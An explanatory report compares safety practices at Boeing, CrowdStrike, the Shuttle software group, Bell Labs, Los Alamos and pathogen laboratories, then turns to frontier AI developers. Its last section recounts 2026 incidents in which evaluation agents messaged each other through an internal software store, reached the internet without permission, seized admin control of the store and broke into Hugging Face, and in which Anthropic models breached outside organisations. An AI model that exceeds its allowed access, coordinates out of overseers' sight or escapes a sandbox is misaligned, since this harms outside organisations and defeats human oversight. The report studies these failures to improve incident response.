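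Airline safety also varies by country. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups and found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the worst group as in the best. Since airlines everywhere buy jets from the same few manufacturers, much of this gap probably comes from training, maintenance, airports and regulation. But the grouping itself explains part of the gap, because it was based on safety records. Poorer countries may also fly more old aircraft and more turboprops, which had four times the accident rate of jets in IATA's figures for 2025. In ICAO's audits of safety oversight, governments scored 69% on average and were particularly weak at fixing known problems and keeping enough qualified staff.

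Training's contribution is the hardest to measure. In the 1980s airlines widely adopted *crew resource management*, which teaches junior pilots to challenge captains and captains to listen. It spread at about the same time as the new cockpits, so we can't use accident rates to separate their effects.

Airlines also share safety data with their rivals. In 1997, American airlines, manufacturers and the national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formed a joint safety team. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft and regulations. The risk fell faster than it did worldwide. However, the team began soon after two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people in one year, and the risk would probably have fallen from that level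 anyway.

One of the FAA's examples suggests why nobody can divide up the credit neatly. Pooled data showed that terrain warnings were often going off when there was no danger, and pilots were becoming used to them. The joint team worked out what triggered the false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them. The warnings save lives only if a manufacturer builds a good device, airlines install it and pilots trust it, so the value of each contribution depends on the others.

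Rivals have a good commercial reason to cooperate on safety, since a crash at one airline frightens other airlines' passengers too. They have less reason to cooperate on designing new aircraft.

### The 737 MAX

Regulators first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its own short-haul jet with more efficient engines, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. This was faster and cheaper, and it meant that pilots who already flew the 737 might not need simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots did need it.

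The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher because the 737 sits close to the ground. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

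MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when sensors detected both a steep angle and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed handling problems at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS also work at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. G-forces are small in slow flight, so Boeing dropped the g-force requirement. MCAS could now act on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

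The aircraft had two of these vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing employee had asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing delivered the aircraft with this weakness anyway. Comparing the two sensors wouldn't have shown which was wrong, but MCAS could have switched itself off when they disagreed, much as the Airbus A310's flaps did when their two programs disagreed. Boeing later made this change. An alert meant to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed also didn't work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it had found out.

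Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction. Federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Airline pilots were less well prepared, because most did not know MCAS existed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

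On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The crew did so and landed safely, but the captain's report did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day MCAS forced the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

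The FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

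Boeing's error with the MAX was more like the one that destroyed Ariane 5 than the one behind Challenger. With both the MAX and Ariane 5, engineers gave existing software a new job without fully reconsidering what could go wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats the MAX as another case of normalised deviance, like Challenger, but the comparison is only partly convincing. NASA's engineers had seen burnt O-rings on flight after flight, while MCAS had no history of malfunctions on passenger flights that Boeing could have come to accept.

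### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking of a new aircraft on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them. In a 2016 survey of these representatives at Boeing, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which representatives apparently did not tell the FAA important things they knew. Four of them knew about the test pilot's slow response. Another agreed in 2013 that Boeing should describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes of a meeting, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The committee accepted that not all of this broke the rules, but it took the loss of two apparently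 compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

Delegation has advantages. The manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and in March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA delegated work throughout the decades in which flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. But a reviewer is supposed to catch what the manufacturer's engineers missed, which is harder if the manufacturer sets the reviewer's pay. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more say over which of their employees could represent the agency.

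Schedule pressure affected both the design office and the factory. The MAX programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, urged his superior to halt production because rushed work was causing defects. Pierson testified that he had said the military would stop in such conditions, and that the superior replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

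### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an almost new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole happened to be empty.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. Nobody recorded this, so nobody knew to check the bolts when the plug was closed. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever opened a plug, and he was on holiday. The aircraft then made about 150 flights as the plug gradually moved upwards.

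In June 2025 the Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and criticised the FAA for failing to correct repeated problems with Boeing's records. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme requires a signature for every covered part. At Boeing that signature was missing, and requiring it would probably have revealed the missing bolts.

This failure occurred in production, so fixing the flawed design of the MCAS software could not have prevented it. An expert panel appointed under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other staff saw the company's safety culture very differently. The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories.

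The FAA has since relaxed some of its controls on Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. In November a judge dismissed the criminal case over the two crashes at the government's request, after Boeing had agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. In December Boeing bought back most of the supplier that makes the 737's fuselage, which should make it easier to see who is responsible for a defect. The FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million, equal to about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the blowout.

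### The people who wrote the Space Shuttle's software

A contractor can also do far better than the rest of its industry. IBM wrote the software that flew the Space Shuttle, and the group that maintained it later became part of Loral and then Lockheed Martin. The journalist Charles Fishman described the group in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), when it had about 260 people in an office near NASA's space centre in Houston.

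The group separated the people who wrote the code from those who verified it. The two teams competed, with the writers trying to leave no errors for the verifiers to find. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, had already praised this arrangement. He wrote that the verifiers took "an adversary attitude" and tested the software as if they were its customer.

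The group also kept two large databases. One recorded the history of the code, including when and why anyone had changed each line. The other recorded every error, including how it got into the program, who found it and why earlier checks had missed it. Staff had to fix both the error and whatever in the process had let it through. If a reviewer had missed a mistake because a checklist didn't mention it, for example, staff would change the checklist and search the rest of the program for similar mistakes.

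According to Fishman, the last 11 versions of the program had a total of 17 errors, and the last three had one each. He estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity, about 420,000 lines, would have 5,000. That comparison is too generous, since each new version kept most of the old, well-tested code. Fishman describes one upgrade, for satellite navigation, that involved 6,366 lines. If that was typical of a new version, the group made about one error per 6,000 new or changed lines, which is still more than 70 times better than the one per 84 lines or so in his commercial program. The count also includes only the errors that people had found.

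The same agency paid for this software and accepted the burnt O-rings, so safety records can vary greatly within one organisation. Yet Feynman reported that managers had suggested cutting the software group's expensive tests because the software had worked so well.

The Shuttle's software cost about $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line, mostly to maintain a program that already existed. NASA was the only customer and was unusually willing to pay for this work. The Shuttle's hardware changed slowly, and its software specification filled about 40,000 pages. Most software companies have many customers who want new features quickly, and they can send out corrections after a sale. Their contracts also usually limit what they owe if the product fails. Many contractors, particularly in India, later earned the same top rating for their software process, but the rating assesses how a company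 works rather than how many errors remain in its software.

### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. Its program monitors for attacks from deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update used a list of 21 items, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of the list and crashed. Earlier updates had not triggered this error because they did not use the last item. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the update because the checker also had a fault.

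CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

Each customer had chosen a respected supplier, and most had no way of knowing how many others depended on it. CrowdStrike had tested parts of the system, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines and could have stopped there. It has since begun releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them.

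### When profit supports reliability

Companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent faults that customers notice quickly. Passengers notice a cancelled flight at once, and the airline's managers see the cost in the same month. Alaska Airlines could not have seen that bolts were missing when it accepted its 737, because the cabin wall covered the place where they belonged. Buyers can help by inspecting more carefully, but few could examine a product as closely as NASA's contractor examined the Shuttle's software.

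A dissatisfied customer must also be able to leave. Boeing and Airbus both have waiting lists of several years, and an airline that switches has to retrain its pilots and mechanics. Most of the airlines that had ordered the MAX therefore kept their orders after the crashes. CrowdStrike reported that it retained 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months after its failure. Some customers may have been satisfied with its response, while others probably stayed because of contracts or the trouble of switching.

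Liability can make up for some of this, but only if the expected penalty is large enough. The MAX crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Suppose simulator training would have prevented the crashes and cost Boeing $1 million for each of the roughly 5,000 aircraft then on order, or $5 billion in total. A manager who cared only about money would still have skipped the training if the chance of disaster seemed lower than one in four. The saving would have been certain and the loss only possible, as with the careless firms that grow faster until a rare accident. CrowdStrike's standard contract limits the penalty further by capping the company's liability at roughly what customers have paid.

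The people who make the decision may face different incentives from the company. Boeing gave Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, restricted stock options after the aircraft's first flight in 2016, partly to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The first crash came more than two years later. A company could delay such rewards until a new aircraft has flown safely for a few years, but even that would be too soon to reveal the rarest faults.

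## What do laboratories show?

An airline flies the same routes every day, so it can learn how often things go wrong. A research laboratory may carry out a procedure only a few times before its staff move on to another. They work with materials that nobody fully understands, because understanding them is the purpose of the work. Scientists also make their reputations by finding something new, and good ones expect to choose their own methods. A laboratory that held them to a fixed routine would probably have fewer accidents, but it might make fewer discoveries too. (People also use the word "laboratory" for companies that train AI models, but the cases here come from engineering, physics and biology.)

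### Bell Labs and the transatlantic cable

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced one of the most reliable machines on record. It designed the deep-sea section of TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened on 25 September 1956, according to *20-Year Tubes for Transatlantic Cable* (Radio & TV News, 1957). Signals fade along a cable, so TAT-1 had amplifiers called repeaters every 69 kilometres, each with three valves (vacuum tubes). *Components for Submarine Telephone Cable Repeaters* (Wooley, 1959) explains that each repeater had about 60 components, and that Bell Labs wanted the whole system to run for about 20 years without any of them failing. To replace one, a ship had to lift the cable from the ocean floor, which could cost several hundred thousand dollars.

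Bell Labs used valves in its transatlantic cable instead of the transistor, which it had recently invented, because its engineers did not think the transistor was proven yet (Hackaday, *What lies beneath the first transatlantic communications cables*, 2016). Work on the repeater's flexible housing had started as early as 1919 and finished in 1941, according to *History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications*. Bell Labs then tried the valves in a shorter cable between Key West and Havana from 1950, six years before it relied on them across the Atlantic.

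Bell Labs was also selective. According to the valve catalogue lampes-et-tubes.info, it ran and inspected the valves for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Some 98% would have met the normal limits, but Bell Labs accepted only one in seven. The 306 valves in TAT-1 then worked for 22 years without a failure, until the cable's owners retired it for economic reasons in November 1978. By then, 1,608 valves in seven cable systems had run for 287 million hours in total without trouble, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above about one per 96 million hours.

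The seven-month trial could not have shown this. Even if none of the 306 valves had failed, the trial would have ruled out only failure rates above one per 510,000 hours, and at that rate about a hundred of them would have failed in service. The engineers had to rely on their long experience with valves and their strict selection, much as Downer thinks aircraft makers rely on the record of earlier airliners.

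Few laboratories could afford to work like this. Bell Labs had the money because AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. It also had a good reason to be patient, since AT&T would have had to help pay for repairs and bear the lost revenue after a failure.

### Plutonium at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, had much less time. Its scientists needed to know how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, a condition called criticality. Plutonium gets closer to criticality when a surrounding material reflects escaping neutrons back into it. The scientists, who called this work "tickling the tail of the dragon", moved the reflector into place by hand while watching a neutron counter.

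On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was doing such an experiment alone, late at night, when he dropped a brick of reflector onto the assembly and received a fatal dose of radiation (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *The Dragon Bites Twice*). Nine months later Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to Alvin Graves, who was about to take over his job (Zeilig (2016), *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*). Slotin used a screwdriver to hold two half-shells of beryllium apart around the plutonium. The screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. He pulled them apart almost at once, which probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later.

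These experiments depended on a steady hand, which was usually enough. Los Alamos had three similar accidents before Slotin's. After Daghlian's death it moved the work to a more isolated site, but scientists still did urgent experiments by hand. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists "Hand stacking reflector" as the cause of both deaths.

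After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped all hands-on experiments of this kind and had operators control the equipment from a distance, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). Scientists still made mistakes, and a calculation error caused the next accident on the Commission's list, at Los Alamos in 1952. Nobody was hurt, because the operators were far enough away. Unlike an instruction to take care, distance protected them whether or not they were careful.

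Distance cannot protect people who have to handle the material, as they do when making weapon parts. In 2011 technicians at Los Alamos put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, closer together than the safety limits allowed. No chain reaction followed. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused most work in its plutonium building over criticality safety, and some of that work did not resume for years. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, found that some written procedures left out the criticality limits, that workers often did not consult the procedures, and that the laboratory had too few criticality specialists. The director stopped the work before anyone died, but nearly seventy years after Slotin's accident, safety in that building still depended partly on what experienced people remembered to do.

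### Counting infections and escapes

Unlike a burst of radiation, which harms only the people nearby, a virus can multiply and spread. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) compiles accidents with pathogens from journals, databases and online reports. It lists 309 people who caught infections through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes, including 12 in which the pathogen got outside the building's containment.

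About 69% of the infections came from procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. A few events dominate the totals. One *Salmonella* outbreak, mostly among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories, accounts for 109 of the 309 infections. The worst escape by far was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, when a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and more than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, a disease that usually affects livestock.

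These figures are almost certainly too low. Blacksell and colleagues found 28 infections in all of Europe over nearly 22 years, but *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites a survey that found 94 in Belgium alone between 2007 and 2012. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada, where laboratories have to report accidents to the government, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents there in six years. (Most of those infected were well educated and had years of experience, as Slotin had.) Nearly four-fifths of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found were in North America, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences between laboratories.

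Totals also depend on how researchers search for cases. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 cases between 2000 and 2024. This is more than twice the earlier figure, and the three additional years are unlikely to explain the difference. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

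Some laboratory escapes go unreported and are known only from the descendants of the escaped microbes. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* describes close relatives of a common laboratory strain found in rivers, fruit and vegetables. The genetic evidence suggests that the strain has escaped several times.

The true rate of infection may still have fallen over the past century. In 1951 Sulkin and Pike surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories and found 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. In an earlier study of typhoid infections in laboratories, the route was known in 23 cases, and in 16 of these the person had been sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Mechanical pipettes removed that danger even for careless workers, just as remote control protected workers at Los Alamos. But Blacksell and colleagues warn that an apparent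 fall in published cases proves little, because most countries don't require infections to be reported.

### The drain at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, England. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain about £8 billion. Experts did not believe the 2007 strain was circulating in nature. Its only known British source was Pirbright, a research site a few kilometres from the farm.

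Two organisations shared the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a public body, used small amounts of the virus for research. Merial, a private company, had just grown 12,000 litres of it to make vaccine. Both kept their laboratories at a lower air pressure than outside and filtered the exhaust air twice. Staff had to shower on the way out and then keep away from farm animals for several days. Spratt (2007) reported in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that inspectors found no fault in the main air-handling and filtration systems. He concluded that the virus had most likely escaped through the drains.

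Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid and pumped it into pipes that it shared with the institute. The pipes led to a plant where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Merial's site director thought it very likely that some live virus survived the acid. Spratt estimated that even if the acid had destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the waste from the July batches, about a billion infectious units would have entered the pipes.

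The pipe therefore had to be as secure as a laboratory wall. It was partly clay, and some sections were perhaps 50 years old, with tree roots growing through them and misaligned joints. Surveyors found nothing that would be a major concern in an ordinary drain. In the *Minutes of Evidence* of the Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, one member of Parliament thought part of the problem was that everyone called it a drain.

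Merial expected live virus in its waste, but the biological safety officer at the institute, which ran the shared pipes and the treatment plant, did not know this. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* says the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, found that Merial had met its responsibility to treat the waste before discharging it. So Merial could do what its rules required and still send live virus into a leaking pipe.

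Letters about replacing the pipes went back to 2003. The institute, Merial, the government department Defra and the research council that owned the site had discussed the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories and was also the institute's largest customer. A separate agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and it and Defra did not exchange reports.

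Defra's regulator knew that live virus probably entered the drains at Pirbright but relied on caustic soda to kill it. Anderson (2008) reports in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* that officials accepted this as a "tacit risk" without raising it formally. He describes a "creeping degradation of standards", which is close to Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. The case also resembles the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, because nobody was looking at all of the site's risks together.

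Heavy rain around 20 July may have brought virus to the surface. Lorries carried uncovered soil from building work on the site along the lane beside the first infected farm. Spratt thought this was the most plausible route, but he had no direct evidence of virus in the soil. Genetic tests could not show whether the virus came from Merial or the institute, because it differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six. By the end of September the disease had reached eight farms.

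Defra let Merial restart work with live virus in early November, after the site had relined and sealed the pipes and Merial had installed equipment to heat its waste. Within two weeks a faulty valve again released live virus into the drains, but the repaired pipes contained it. The institute told Anderson that nobody had informed it that production had resumed, although the licence required the two to agree on how to share information. The repair had worked, as NASA's new booster joint did after Challenger, but the organisations still failed to communicate. The UK government made the Health and Safety Executive responsible for inspecting such laboratories in April 2008.

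### Anthrax in Atlanta

In June 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared extracts of anthrax bacteria for colleagues who were testing a quicker way to identify dangerous microbes. The colleagues worked in laboratories with less protection, so the extracts had to be free of living bacteria. The scientists used a chemical treatment that another team had developed for a different organism. They put samples on culture plates, saw no growth after a day, and sent the extracts to their colleagues. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the plates, which happened to still be in the incubator.

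Dozens of employees may have breathed in anthrax, and many took antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and Blacksell and colleagues record the event as an internal escape. In its own investigation, the CDC put most weight on the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. A reviewer might have asked why the experiment needed a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done.

The clean plates were weaker evidence than they seemed, because anthrax forms tough spores and a few survivors may take more than a day to show. Other laboratories made similar mistakes. A British government laboratory accidentally sent out live anthrax in 2012, and in 2015 the American military discovered that its laboratories had been shipping anthrax they had not fully killed. Laboratories kill bacteria before sending them out far more often than they repeat most experiments, so their combined results could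 have shown how often each method fails. But no laboratory handled enough batches to learn this alone, and nobody was collecting the results from all of them.

### Safe enough, or too poorly reported to tell?

People who think laboratories are safe enough can point to the small quantities they handle and their many layers of protection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* says that American laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 led to infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people were approved to work with these materials in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, there was one reported infection for about every 6,800 person-years of work. The vaccine plants at Lanzhou and Pirbright, by contrast, handled pathogens on an industrial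 scale, which few research laboratories do.

Small quantities are less reassuring when the material can multiply. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a research institute in Beijing, and Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases and 747 people exposed. Layers of protection can also fail to make up for each other's failures. At Pirbright the caustic soda may have killed all the virus that reached it, but it could not kill the virus that leaked out beforehand.

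The American record doesn't rule out serious outbreaks either. Even if laboratories reported everything, seven years without an infection spreading to anyone else can exclude only a rate above about three such cases in seven years. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks among the public, but that number can't be turned into a rate. Nobody has an official count even of the world's high-containment laboratories just below the top safety level, though there are probably several thousand.

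Better statistics can't make up for unreported accidents. Dhawan (2025), in *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks*, used a model to try to predict which accidents would lead to deaths or large outbreaks. Given one accident that led to a large outbreak and one that did not, the model would rank them correctly about 77% of the time, though with wide margins of error. But Dhawan built it from reported accidents, so it is little help in estimating how often accidents happen.

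On balance, the American figures are fairly good evidence that deaths are rare among people who work with closely regulated pathogens. They are much weaker evidence about laboratories elsewhere, or about the chance of an outbreak that spreads well beyond the building. The sceptics are right that the record is too poor to settle those questions.

Several kinds of data would help to settle the matter:

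- **Accidents and the amount of work.** Every country would require laboratories to report infections, escapes and near misses, along with how many people worked with each pathogen and for how long. Without the second part, a busy laboratory looks more dangerous than a quiet one.
- **Blood tests.** Staff would give a sample when they start and another each year. If the tests revealed about as many infections as the reports, the reports could be trusted. If they revealed ten times as many, the present figures would be nearly worthless. (For common diseases, researchers would also need to test people who work elsewhere.)
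- **Genetic records of laboratory stocks.** An outside body could compare them with the strains in new outbreaks. This would also find escapes that the laboratory had not noticed.
- **Direct tests of containment.** Inspectors could look for live pathogens in waste, or release a harmless microbe inside and see whether it gets out.

The last of these may be the cheapest. Merial had been pouring its thickest waste into a shared drain for years, but when Spratt's team visited Pirbright, neither Merial nor Defra had any data on how well citric acid killed the virus in that waste.

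## Do the lessons carry over to companies that build advanced AI?

*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble both the corporations and the laboratories in this report. They compete for customers as Boeing does, and they work with something nobody fully understands. For years outsiders mostly had to guess how these companies treated warning signs. Then in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and it published an account, with dates, of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

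### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do that help the company decide which safeguards it needs. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models.

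The first signs had appeared two months earlier. On 12 May an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal software store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and began to leave their own. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access. The agents went on exchanging messages in June.

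On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the software store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call response staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Nobody looked again until a week later, after the agents had used the store so heavily that it crashed.

This time responders saw that the agents had taken over the store. They took it offline on 5 July and spent two days rebuilding it and closing the routes they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages, and three days later the attack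 began.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's investigators to files that the agents had collected, which included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in when it heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

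### How long did detection take?

Two other cases from 2026 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites that summer, including a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August. On 30 July its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April.

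| Event | Began | When the company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages | 12 May | About 26 May | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May | About 26 May | Probably a few days at most |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software store | 26 June | Alarm on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | One day to the alarm, nine to the takeover |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
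| Probing of the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's breaches | April | Disclosed on 30 July | At least three months to disclosure |

Anthropic may have noticed its breaches some time before disclosing them. The table also leaves out any incident nobody has found yet, so an average of these delays would be too low.

OpenAI noticed trouble inside its own network fairly quickly but took longer to notice what its agents had done to other people. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, when OpenAI was still unaware of its own role. Six events are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that watches only its own machines would be slow to see damage elsewhere.

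Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failures to act are harder to excuse, because better alarms would not have prevented them. A team noticed agents on the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the attack began. NASA had nine years to act on its engineers' first warnings about the Shuttle's booster joint. An AI company may have only weeks, so if it passed bad news upwards at NASA's pace, its leaders would learn of a danger long after the harm was done.

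### Who could have stopped the run?

On 27 June the question went to the on-call staff. Stopping an evaluation endangers nobody, and the company can run it again the next week. In this respect an evaluation is more like a landing on an aircraft carrier, which any sailor may call off, than a landing at a busy airport. OpenAI would have lost very little by adopting a rule that any responder can stop a run and should do so when in doubt.

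The on-call staff may have let the run continue because the behaviour looked familiar. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a model's habit of getting good scores in ways its designers did not intend, and OpenAI calls it a common problem in training and evaluations. People who have seen hundreds of agents cheat on tests could easily assume that another case is routine. This is a guess, but it fits the advice from high-reliability research to distrust labels that make a new problem look like an old one.

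It was also unclear whose problem this was. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit neatly into the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can take several specialist teams. Responsibility for the leaking drain at Pirbright was similarly unclear, because the drain carried one organisation's waste through pipes that another ran. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to such an incident and who may pause or end the work.

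Someone with the authority to stop the work also needs a way to do it. OpenAI took three days after it understood what had happened to shut down the known workloads using this family of research models. On 29 July, nine days after the discovery, it found and shut down one more version. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent in a later incident. In August the company was still developing tools to let responders halt evaluations anywhere in its systems.

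Most of this history comes from OpenAI itself, which deserves some credit for publishing dates that embarrass it. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May, the advice on 27 June or the repairs after the crash. The reviewers therefore studied mainly what the agents did, rather than the earlier human decisions that are most relevant to an organisation.

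### The critics

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He thinks this practice relies on too much optimism about solving problems as they arise, and that the company builds with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear industry or aviation.

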